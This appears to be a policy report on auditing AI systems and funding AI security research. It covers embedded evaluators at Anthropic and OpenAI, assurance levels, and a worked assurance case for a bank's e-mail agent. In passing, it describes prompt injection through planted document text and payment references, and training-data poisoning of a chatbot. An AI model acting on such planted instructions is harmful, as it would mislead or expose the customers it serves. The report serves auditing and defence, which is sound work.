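Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and a stolen model would run without its owner's safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors access without letting them take anything away.

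A developer can protect its model during an audit by giving auditors an interface through which they run their own analyses but can't copy the model's parameters. It can also give them a mock model to develop their tests on, then run those tests on the real one. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts can penalise any auditor who reveals what they saw.

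The interfaces aren't fully developed. An auditor could reconstruct the model's parameters from some internal values, so developers and auditors need a way to settle disputes about individual requests. Brundage and colleagues mention that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer, but so far only on small models not in commercial use.

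Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors because rivals regularly recruit employees. That weakens the case for refusing access to auditors who work on site under supervision, although each extra person with access adds some risk. Calderbrook's auditor could read the code on a bank laptop and test a copy of the agent loaded with invented customer records, without seeing real ones.

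### Four levels of assurance

A reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell whether someone sent queries for three weeks or inspected a company for three years. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks; queries to several versions of a system, and a few documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between the documents and actual practice |
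| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, logs and staff interviews | Careless work and selective reporting of good results | Problems in anything not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; full internals and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

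They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4.

The scale is a proposal, and several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI developers and would benefit from more demand for audits. It's still useful because auditors who use it must state what a clean result could have missed. At the first two levels, auditors can find mistakes but are unlikely to catch a company that deliberately deceives them.

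### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. An agent can cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally, as in the Hugging Face breach. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the breach supports it.

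The first firm Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

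In October, Anthropic gave METR much wider access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the first of them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) give more of the terms.

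| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Agreed models, periods and questions |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to redact evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
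| Right to object | METR can question redactions publicly | Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can say so.

Of the other three assessors, METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough. Goodfire studies the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, though Goodfire declined.

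Critics told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the investigations but agrees that they don't meet Altman's pledge.

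The criticism seems fair, because people who disagree with an official account may not be on a list the company draws up. On the scale Brundage and colleagues propose, Apollo Research's pilot resembles level 2 in length and technical access but is narrower in scope. METR's position at Anthropic is stronger but still falls short of level 3, which requires full access to every model and authority to examine anything.

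Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss the inspectors, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement.

Outside reviewers have published unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of AI systems that carry out AI research. It concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tries to mark every conclusion that draws on unpublished evidence, and says it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers need such statements to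 decide how much weight to give a finding they can't check.

### Evidence, and tests of a system's purpose

The code is stronger evidence than a manager's assurance that the agent opens only one record, but it proves little unless the auditor also confirms that the bank is running that version. Auditors should choose their own samples, because a sample chosen by the bank might never include a failure. Even a random sample can miss failures. If staff skipped the required review for 2% of software changes, a random sample of 50 changes would include none of the unreviewed ones about 36% of the time.

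The auditor then needs a definition of a successful attack. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, usually count a success when they get unauthorised access or disrupt a service. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that an attacker may need neither. In their example, an AI assistant sorts a company's security alerts. An attacker plants text in a document that the assistant later reads, and the assistant downgrades a serious alert, even though the attacker hasn't stolen a password or broken into a server.

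They propose to count an attack as successful if a realistic attacker can make the system violate its purpose. The test has six steps:

1. Define what the system must achieve, precisely enough to test.
2. Identify which of the model's outputs and actions affect that objective.
3. List the ways an attacker could influence them.
4. Decide what behaviour counts as failure.
5. Run attack scenarios, repeatedly if the system's behaviour varies.
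6. Report how the attack led to the failure, how often it worked and what would prevent it.

There are five possible results, which for Calderbrook's agent might look like this.

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | An e-mail repeatedly makes the agent send one customer's balance to another |
| Conditional penetration | This happens only when two customers share an e-mail address |
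| Susceptibility | An e-mail makes the first model choose the wrong request type, but nobody receives another person's data |
| Failure without an attack | The model misunderstands an honest but badly written message |
| No penetration observed | None of the tested scenarios works |

The finding would change from susceptibility to a confirmed penetration if the bank had also listed answering the customer's question as an objective. The method therefore depends on a complete list of objectives, and a company could improve its results by leaving one out. The proposal offers a framework and a worked example, but no evidence that testers who use it find more flaws. It does direct testers to failures that a conventional test could overlook, such as a false reply sent from the bank's genuine address.

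### An assurance case for the e-mail agent

The auditor can present the findings as an assurance case, which divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and remaining doubts for each. For example, the bank might want to claim that "no outside message can cause customer records to leave the bank".

As worded, the claim is false. When Ms Okafor asks for her balance, the agent e-mails it to her, so an outside message has caused part of her record to leave the bank. The agent also passes that data to the language model's supplier, unless the model runs on the bank's own servers. Clerks answer the messages that the agent can't handle, so a persuasive fraudster might get records from one of them. Even if 60 staged frauds fooled no clerk, the success rate could be as high as about 5%, or one success a month if fraudsters made 20 attempts a month.

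The evidence could support the narrower claim that no outside message can make the e-mail agent send information from a customer's record to anyone except that customer's address on file and the model's supplier. This claim would be false only if the agent opened the wrong record, mixed up two customers' data, sent the reply to the wrong address or released the data by some other route. Even if the claim is true, customers' data stays private only if they control their addresses on file and the supplier keeps the data confidential.

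| Part of the argument | Rests on | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens only the sender's record | Enforced limit | The code, the database permissions and failed attempts to open another record | Two customers may share an address |
| The reply goes only to the address on file | Enforced limit | The code, and a mail server that refuses any other recipient | The mail server may have an unknown flaw |
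| The data have no other way out | Enforced limit | Models without tools, replies in plain text without links, and blocked network connections | There may be a route that nobody listed |
| The reply contains no other customer's data | Test results | 3,000 test messages without a mix-up | Rare mix-ups may not have appeared |
| The customer controls the address on file | Assumption | Customers have to log in to change it | A thief may have broken into the mailbox |
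| The supplier keeps the data confidential | Assumption | The contract, and an outside auditor's report if the bank can get one | The bank can't inspect the supplier's servers |

The fourth row is the weakest technical part of the case. The bank's software opens only one record, but the bank can't see how the supplier's servers keep different requests apart. The auditor could give each invented customer a unique code, send 3,000 messages and search each reply for another customer's code. If none appeared, the rate of mix-ups would probably be below 1 in 1,000. At 20,000 messages a day, that could still mean up to 20 mix-ups daily. The bank can also have its own software block any reply containing an account number that isn't in the sender's record. That would put an enforced limit on account numbers, but assurance about names and other details would still depend on the tests.

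The auditor should also look for outside text in unexpected places. Anyone who sends Ms Okafor a penny can write the payment reference, which becomes part of her record. The second model never receives her e-mail, but it may receive that reference, so an attacker could use it to plant instructions. The narrower claim would still hold, because the model has no tools and the software still sends the reply only to her. But the attacker might make the agent give her false advice. The bank should leave payment references out of the model's input, and it needs a separate assurance case covering misleading replies. That case would rest mostly on attack tests, because the bank can't use a fixed rule to check whether a reply is true.

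A favourable report could then state that, for a named version of the agent, three parts of the claim rest on limits the auditor checked, one on tests and two on assumptions. The report couldn't rule out an attack that uses a route missing from the argument. Allahbakhsh and colleagues similarly point out that a test that finds nothing shows only that the tested attack scenarios failed under the stated conditions.

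### When the system changes

An audit describes a system as it was on certain dates. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions about AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend matching the frequency of each check to how quickly its subject changes. An auditor might review management procedures once a year, check again after a new release or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings continuously. The audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when a condition they depend on no longer holds.

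The assurance case helps the bank decide what to check again when the system changes. If the supplier changes the language model, testers must repeat the tests for mixed-up data and wrong request types, but the evidence about the database permissions remains valid. If programmers add a request type that attaches a document, the auditor must recheck every way data can leave the system. If the bank lets the agent read a customer's earlier messages, the second model will see text that an attacker may have written, and the auditor should reassess the whole argument before the feature goes live.

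## The skills, tools and test facilities still missing

An auditor of Calderbrook's e-mail agent has to read the code that limits the agent's access and write attacks on the language model behind it. These tasks belong to two professions, and each tends to miss what the other would notice. A penetration tester might not realise that a payment reference can carry instructions to a model, and a machine learning researcher might never ask who can replace the bank's model file.

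### What the two professions know

Security teams know how intruders get into networks and how to investigate afterwards, but Musser and colleagues point out that recognising an attack on a model can take data science expertise that many of them lack. Machine learning researchers have that expertise but seldom apply it to whole systems. By some counts, adversarial machine learning made up less than 1% of academic AI research in 2023, and much of it concerned adversarial examples, whose realism is disputed.

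In the best-known survey of industry, from 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed machine learning engineers and incident responders at 28 organisations. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), most organisations lacked the tools and knowledge to protect their models. They worried most about poisoning, probably because of the publicity over Tay, and little about their suppliers. Many assumed that large companies had already tested the security of machine learning libraries, or that a cloud provider would handle security. The study covered only organisations with mature machine learning teams, so others were probably less prepared.

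*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) contrasted the more than 2,300 papers published in the previous six years with a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they weren't equipped to protect their models. If Anderson meant Kumar's survey, that would be 25 of 28 organisations. Anderson, who tested Microsoft's own systems, found that ordinary access controls were still the most important protection.

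More recent evidence is thin. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. People with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a machine learning background showed no significant link. This fits the usual account of the two professions, but the sample can't establish it, because ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, leaving only two for comparison. The p-values for work experience were also close, at 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning. More usefully, five of the 12 had come across security flaws in their own machine learning projects.

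Kakkad and colleagues studied 15 students who were already keen on security. Many security students learn from "capture the flag" contests, in which players attack a practice system to find a hidden code. Nine of the 15 had learned about attacks on websites this way, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning. The team built two exercises, including one in which players poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that the chatbot mistakes one product for another. Afterwards, more students agreed that such contests were a good way to learn about machine learning. The study did not measure their skill. A stronger study would have students secure an unfamiliar system a month later and compare them with students who had only attended lectures.

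### How many auditors a country would need

Some published numbers are available for the United States. Six AI companies signed the White House accord and Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, which makes seven developers. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI took six people four months, which gives a size for one examination. The table adds a second group, systems like Calderbrook's that banks, hospitals and public agencies run. Every figure for that group is an assumption.

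| | Leading developers | Deployed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Number covered | 7 (published) | 1,000 (assumed) |
| Person-days per audit | 480 (Apollo Research's team, at 20 working days a month) | 40 (assumed: two people for four weeks) |
| Audits per year | 1 each (assumed) | 1 each (assumed) |
| Person-days per year | 3,360 | 40,000 |
| Auditors needed, if each spends 160 days a year on audits (assumed) | 21 | 250 |

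The 480 days seem plausible. At an assumed $2,000 a day, they would cost $960,000, close to the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their second level of assurance.

The estimate for deployed systems is much less certain. The country would need about 63 auditors for 500 systems if each audit took 20 days, but 2,500 for 5,000 systems if each took 80 days. Checking model updates would require another 125 people for every 1,000 systems, if suppliers changed their models four times a year and each change took five days to check.

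Public capacity is far below what auditing 1,000 systems a year would require. Edwards reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations in total by May 2026, so 1,000 audits would be about 25 times that number every year. CAISI's evaluations also mostly concern the risks models pose to national security rather than whether a buyer's system resists attack. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that in February CAISI was also looking for outside companies to run openly available models for it.

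Auditing leading developers therefore requires recruiting a few dozen very good auditors, while ordinary systems need hundreds, who would have to be trained. If each team of two pairs a security specialist with a machine learning specialist, the scarcer profession limits the number of teams. Better tools and shared tests would reduce the days each audit takes, which may increase capacity sooner than training more people.

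### What the free tools do and leave undone

Attack libraries are public collections of ready-made attacks. CleverHans, an early example, covers white-box and black-box tests. An engineer connects a model to the library and chooses an attack and a limit on the change to each input. The library then produces the altered inputs, and the engineer counts how many fool the model. Tools for language models work similarly but send hostile prompts. Defence libraries supply code for methods such as adversarial training or differential privacy.

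Defences take much more work to use than the models they protect. At the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe, one participant said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds. Standard machine learning libraries made it easy to build hundreds of kinds of model, but very few offered much support for common defences.

That was in 2022, and AI coding assistants can now write many of those lines. Much of the remaining work is choosing and testing the defence. Suppose Calderbrook decided to use adversarial training on its document checker. The figures below are rough assumptions for one experienced engineer.

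| Task | Days |
|---|---|
| Connect the attack library to the whole system, including the step that resizes photographs | 3 |
| Set up adversarial training and choose its settings | 10 |
| Write attacks designed for the finished defence | 10 |
| Add logs and alerts | 5 |
| Total | 28 |

Computing time adds to this. If ordinary fine-tuning took ten hours, adversarial training would take about 90, and trying five settings one after another would take nearly 19 days. The bank would also have to repeat some of the tests every quarter, after it retrains the classifier.

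A coding assistant would help most with the first and last tasks. A shared library could reduce the work further by including the resizing step in its attacks and using safe image functions by default. Its developers could test it by giving it to engineers with no background in adversarial machine learning and checking whether they find known flaws in a practice system within a day.

### A public test for face recognition

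Musser and colleagues want governments to go beyond writing standards and provide test facilities. Their example is NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, a voluntary test that any developer can enter. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) describe the procedure in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*:

1. The developer sends NIST finished software that works with a published interface.
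2. NIST runs it on a few sample images to confirm that it gives the same outputs as on the developer's own computers.
3. NIST measures its speed, then runs it on large collections of images, many of which developers never see.
4. NIST publishes the error rates, and updates the comparison whenever another algorithm completes the test.

The software is not allowed to learn from the test images or contact any outside server. If NIST catches it trying to do either, NIST stops all of that developer's tests and deletes the reports. NIST normally lets a developer submit one algorithm every four months, partly to limit how fast the developer can tune its software to the test.

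NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) explains that the test has since been renamed and split in two, with one part for identifying people and the other for analysing images. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* counts 38 submissions in the October and November 2026 updates, 13 of them from newcomers. With the software set to wrongly match two different people only once in a million comparisons, the best algorithm failed to match 0.14% of genuine travellers when comparing visa photographs with pictures from border crossings. With pictures from self-service kiosks, the best algorithm failed on 3.72%, about 27 times as many. Biometric Update advises buyers to look for the dataset closest to their own conditions and to name the exact version tested in the contract.

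A shared test covers far more products than auditors could. Neurotechnology, a participating company, says the results table lists 451 developers. A 40-day audit of each would occupy about 113 people for a year. But the test checks less than an audit would, because it measures errors on ordinary pictures and leaves out the system around the software.

NIST has also run a public test that involved attackers. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) measured how well software detects spoofing in ordinary two-dimensional pictures. The attacks included silicone masks and replayed recordings, according to ID Tech Wire's *ID R&D Outperforms in NIST's Passive Presentation Attack Detection Evaluation*. A company press release on GuruFocus quotes the report's count of about 20,000 attack attempts in nine categories and 21,000 genuine presentations, and adds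 that NIST kept some attack types secret. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that the best of the 82 algorithms caught most attempts and that combining algorithms improved the results.

NIST's evaluation is the closest existing model for a public security test, and NIST was right to keep some attacks secret. But a fixed collection of attacks can't include a mask designed to beat a particular algorithm. A developer may also tune its product to the test over many submissions. NIST could reduce both problems by adding new attacks each year, designed against the algorithms that currently score highest.

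### NIST's 2026 testbed

In July 2026 NIST launched a similar programme for AI models in general, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). It keeps its test data secret so that no model can have learned the answers in training. NIST (2026) invites data providers to contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and in return they learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, from a handful of tests to hundreds, but gives no dates.

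The programme started with three tasks and one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the tasks, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores of "Example Model 1", an openly available model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

| Task | Trials | Score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Classify measurements of quantum dots, tiny devices that trap electrons | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
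| Check whether software has read variations in a human genome correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Decide whether video frames show a public safety emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

On the genome task, the average covers two error rates: how often the model accepts a wrong reading and how often it rejects a correct one. The model did slightly worse than random guessing, which would score 0.5. One model's scores can't show how the leading systems compare, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks.

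None of the three tasks tests security, but the arrangement for data providers could allow a task that does. A group of banks could contribute photographs of specimen identity cards, some genuine and some forged, blurred or cropped, and NIST could report how many forgeries each model accepts. According to NIST's draft guidance, as Smith (2026) summarises it in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, automated tests work best on tasks that stay stable over time, but attackers adapt. A good security test would therefore combine an automated test of every model with a fixed number of days in which skilled people attack the models that do best.

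The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it measures their ability to hack other systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration has declined to release key documents about it. Some secrecy about hacking tests is reasonable, but a buyer choosing between products needs something closer to the face recognition test, with public methods, public scores and private test data.

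### Five questions worth funding

More auditors and better facilities won't help much if the tests are unreliable. Five research questions follow from the gaps described so far. The thresholds are only suggestions.

The most urgent question is whether a test can predict resistance to attacks that nobody has written yet, because the other four also depend on good tests. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that NIST guidance from February 2026 separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar new ones. The guidance's statistical methods can use the first to estimate the second, but future attacks may not resemble past ones. Researchers could test 20 systems, publish a 90% prediction interval for each one's attack success rate, then give the systems to new attackers with a fixed budget. If the prediction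 method works, about 18 of the 20 results should fall within their intervals. The intervals also have to be narrow, because an interval from 0% to 100% would contain any result.

Many flaws would be easier to deal with if models could be repaired without full retraining, but it is difficult to show that a repair has removed the flaw. Musser and colleagues note that some formal definitions of a "patch" for a model turned out not to guarantee that the patch removed the vulnerability. A convincing repair would reduce new attackers' success rate by nine-tenths, even when they know how the repair works, and lower ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It would also need less than a tenth of the computing used in full retraining and leave the model no weaker against other attacks.

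Auditors would save the most time if their evidence remained valid after a model update. Suppose an update doubles the success rate of attacks on an agent from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 1,140 independent attempts on each version. Few buyers will do that several times a year. Researchers could test ten successive versions of a model fully, then look for a check that detects the same changes with a tenth of the attempts. An obvious first step is to run identical attacks on consecutive versions and study only those whose outcome changed.

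Detecting attacks on a live system depends partly on what its logs record. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary describes a simple first step, which is to carry out known attacks and check that each leaves a recognisable trace in the logs. The harder test is to have outsiders stage new attacks at times the security team doesn't know. For Calderbrook, a good detector might catch 80% of these new attacks within an hour and raise no more than five false alarms a day. At 20,000 messages a day, that is at most one false alarm per 4,000 messages, a fortieth of the rate for the filter considered earlier.

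Insurers and buyers need a measure that gives similar results whoever carries out the test. Suppose forgers make 240 attempts a year on Calderbrook's document checker, and each success costs £1,000. If one laboratory measures a success rate of 5% and another measures 20%, the expected annual loss is £12,000 by the first result and £48,000 by the second, so an insurer can't set a sensible premium. To check a measure's consistency, three laboratories could each test the same ten products with the same attack budget. The measure would be usable if their results for the same product varied much less than results between products. An insurer would then have to check, over several years of claims, whether customers with the worse-scoring products lost more money.

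## The case for public funding, and the objections

Calderbrook would benefit from answers to those five research questions, but so would every other bank, including those that paid nothing towards the research. Companies may also spend too little on AI security because part of the loss from an attack falls on other people, or because buyers can't tell good protection from bad. All three problems can justify government action, but only the first is specifically an argument for funding research.

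### When someone else bears the loss

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argues that poor security comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. His first example is cash machine fraud. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively, so they had much less fraud.

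Suppose a leak of customer records at Calderbrook would cost £20m in total. The bank would bear 30% of that, and its customers and other banks would bear the rest through identity fraud. A defence costing £1m a year would cut the yearly chance of such a leak by 10 percentage points.

| Per year | Everyone together | Calderbrook alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | £2m | £0.6m |
| Cost of the defence | £1m | £1m |
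| Net result | £1m gain | £0.4m loss |

The defence is worth buying, but a bank that considers only its own finances won't buy it. A subsidy of just over £0.4m a year would change the bank's decision. So would a law that made the bank pay for at least half the damage, or a regulator that required the defence. This example therefore supports liability or regulation as much as public funding. Liability and regulation also avoid charging taxpayers for a risk that the bank creates.

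However, liability won't always persuade a company to buy the defence. A start-up with assets of £5m can't pay for a £20m leak, so the defence would save it at most £0.5m a year, and it still wouldn't buy it. Victims may also be unable to show which company leaked their data. Regulation avoids both problems, but only if the regulator knows which defences work, and somebody has to do that research.

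### When buyers can't judge security

Anderson borrows an argument about used cars from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000.

Buyers of AI security have the same difficulty. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can stop nearly every fixed attack but hardly any adaptive ones. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first result and look better than a competitor that had paid for a better defence and a harder test.

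Certificates help only if buyers can trust the evaluator. Anderson contrasts an early US scheme, in which the government evaluated products it intended to use, with later schemes in which vendors paid and so had a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations, and didn't find the scheme satisfactory in any of them. Those disputes are a small, non-random sample, but the same incentive makes company-paid AI audits hard to trust.

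Competition makes the problem worse. In markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first company may win most of the customers. Anderson considers it rational there to release a product early and make it secure a few versions later. Strict security would also make a platform harder for other developers to build on, and a young platform needs those developers. Companies that sell AI agents probably face similar pressure.

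These problems mainly require disclosure rules and independent tests. Public money has some role because every buyer can use a published test result, but no single buyer has a reason to pay for one on everyone's behalf.

### Knowledge that other firms can use

Now suppose the law makes every company pay for all the damage its systems cause. A research project costing £10m has a one-in-five chance of producing a better defence. If it succeeds, 50 companies will each save £1m a year for two years, until attackers find a way round the defence. The expected benefit is £20m across the 50 companies, but only £0.4m each. No company would fund the project alone, and stricter liability wouldn't help because each company already bears its full losses.

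A security firm might still fund the project. With a one-in-five chance of success, the firm would need £50m from a successful project to break even, or £1m from each of the 50 companies, which would each gain £2m. This works only if customers can judge the product and competitors can't copy it. Some saleable defences meet those conditions and don't need public money.

Knowledge about attacks is hard to sell. A bank can't judge the value of a report on a popular filter's failures until it has read the report, and by then it has little reason to pay. Open tools have a similar problem, because anyone can download them free. The case for public funding is therefore strongest for attack research, shared tests and open tools.

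### What the expert workshops recommended

The July 2022 workshop that Musser and colleagues describe reached a similar conclusion. Participants thought industry might underinvest in security, and wanted public research to complement what companies already had reason to do. Their report, published in 2023, makes three recommendations about research:

- Adversarial machine learning researchers should work more closely with security practitioners.
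- Public AI research programmes should give security more weight and pay for open-source tools.
- Governments should provide test facilities or enable audits as well as writing standards.

Congress had already authorised large sums for AI research in 2020 and 2022. The report asks the agencies that distribute this money, such as the National Science Foundation, to treat security as a necessary part of basic AI research. It proposes no budget and doesn't estimate the return on the research. It also warns that technical work has limited effect while companies treat security as secondary, and most of its recommendations concern procedures and culture.

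The report's estimate that the field made up less than 1% of academic AI research is weak evidence for more funding. It appears to rest on a February 2022 study of AI safety by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya. Safety is a broader subject than security, but the study may have missed some work on confidentiality, so the true share could be higher or lower. The study also predates ChatGPT and most research on prompt injection, so it is a poor guide to the share in 2026. A small share also doesn't show that the next pound spent would do more good here than elsewhere.

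The NSF and its German counterpart, the DFG, held joint workshops in 2021. In *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document*, McDaniel, Holz and colleagues (2021) found that companies using machine learning lacked incentives to pay for robust models. They wanted science to produce guarantees strong enough to justify the expense, and proposed research in three areas: mathematical proofs about models, better ways to collect training data, and safe systems built from models that sometimes fail.

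The last of these has held up best. In 2021, proofs worked only for small models, and language models have since become far larger than those. By contrast, engineers in other fields have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts, as Calderbrook did when it put ordinary software around its e-mail agent.

McDaniel and colleagues also found that German and American researchers mostly cooperated as individuals, without large joint programmes. They left it to others to draw up a detailed plan.

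An earlier US government workshop called for "substantial research investment" in AI and cyber security, according to Vanderbilt University's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Workshop* (2020). Patrick McDaniel co-chaired both that workshop and the German–American one, so the workshops' agreement isn't independent confirmation. Many participants at these events were also researchers who could expect to apply for the money. They may still be right, but their interest in the funding is a reason to look at what earlier programmes achieved.

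### What public programmes have produced

In 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) explained that most defences at the time protected against particular attacks chosen in advance. GARD was supposed to produce more general ones. Intel (2020) described its part of the programme, a joint project with the Georgia Institute of Technology, as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

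GARD's clearest results are shared tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed on which researchers can test defences against known attacks and reproduce the results. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that others started and GARD improved. ExecutiveGov (2021) also lists a public dataset of physical patches, patterns an attacker can place in front of a camera to confuse a model.

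The Pentagon requested $10m for DARPA's GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) programme in the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025, when the work was due to end, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office, and a DARPA official called the programme's defences state of the art. But even the best image classifiers still fail on many pictures altered to fool them, so the programme did not achieve guaranteed robustness.

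The tools could have been worth the money anyway. Assuming they save ten days of an engineer's time on each project, and a day costs $800, 1,250 projects would repay a year of funding at $10m. A funder could check this by counting the projects that use the tools and asking engineers how much time they saved, which would be harder than counting downloads but much more informative.

DARPA's next programme on the subject, SABER, deals with systems that armed forces may use. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that earlier attacks had mostly taken place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data. SABER is meant to create a team that can attack autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles due to enter service within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. BAE Systems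 received a $3.9m contract for part of the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

Elsewhere, the sums governments announced at launch are easier to establish than the sums they later spent. The NSF gave $10m over five years to a centre for trustworthy machine learning led from Penn State, where McDaniel then worked. The UK government launched its Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024 with £8.22m. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute opened a £5m Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000. The fund also covers other safety questions. The EU has funded a research network, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), since 2022.

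| Programme | Known funding | Main purpose | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | $10m requested for 2024 alone | General defences and test tools | Over, with the tools still in public use or at the Pentagon |
| SABER | $3.9m for one contractor | Attack tests on military systems | BAE Systems' contract announced in February |
| TrojAI | Total unclear | Detecting backdoors | Final report published |
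| NSF centre | $10m from 2018 | University research on attacks and defences | Original five-year term over |
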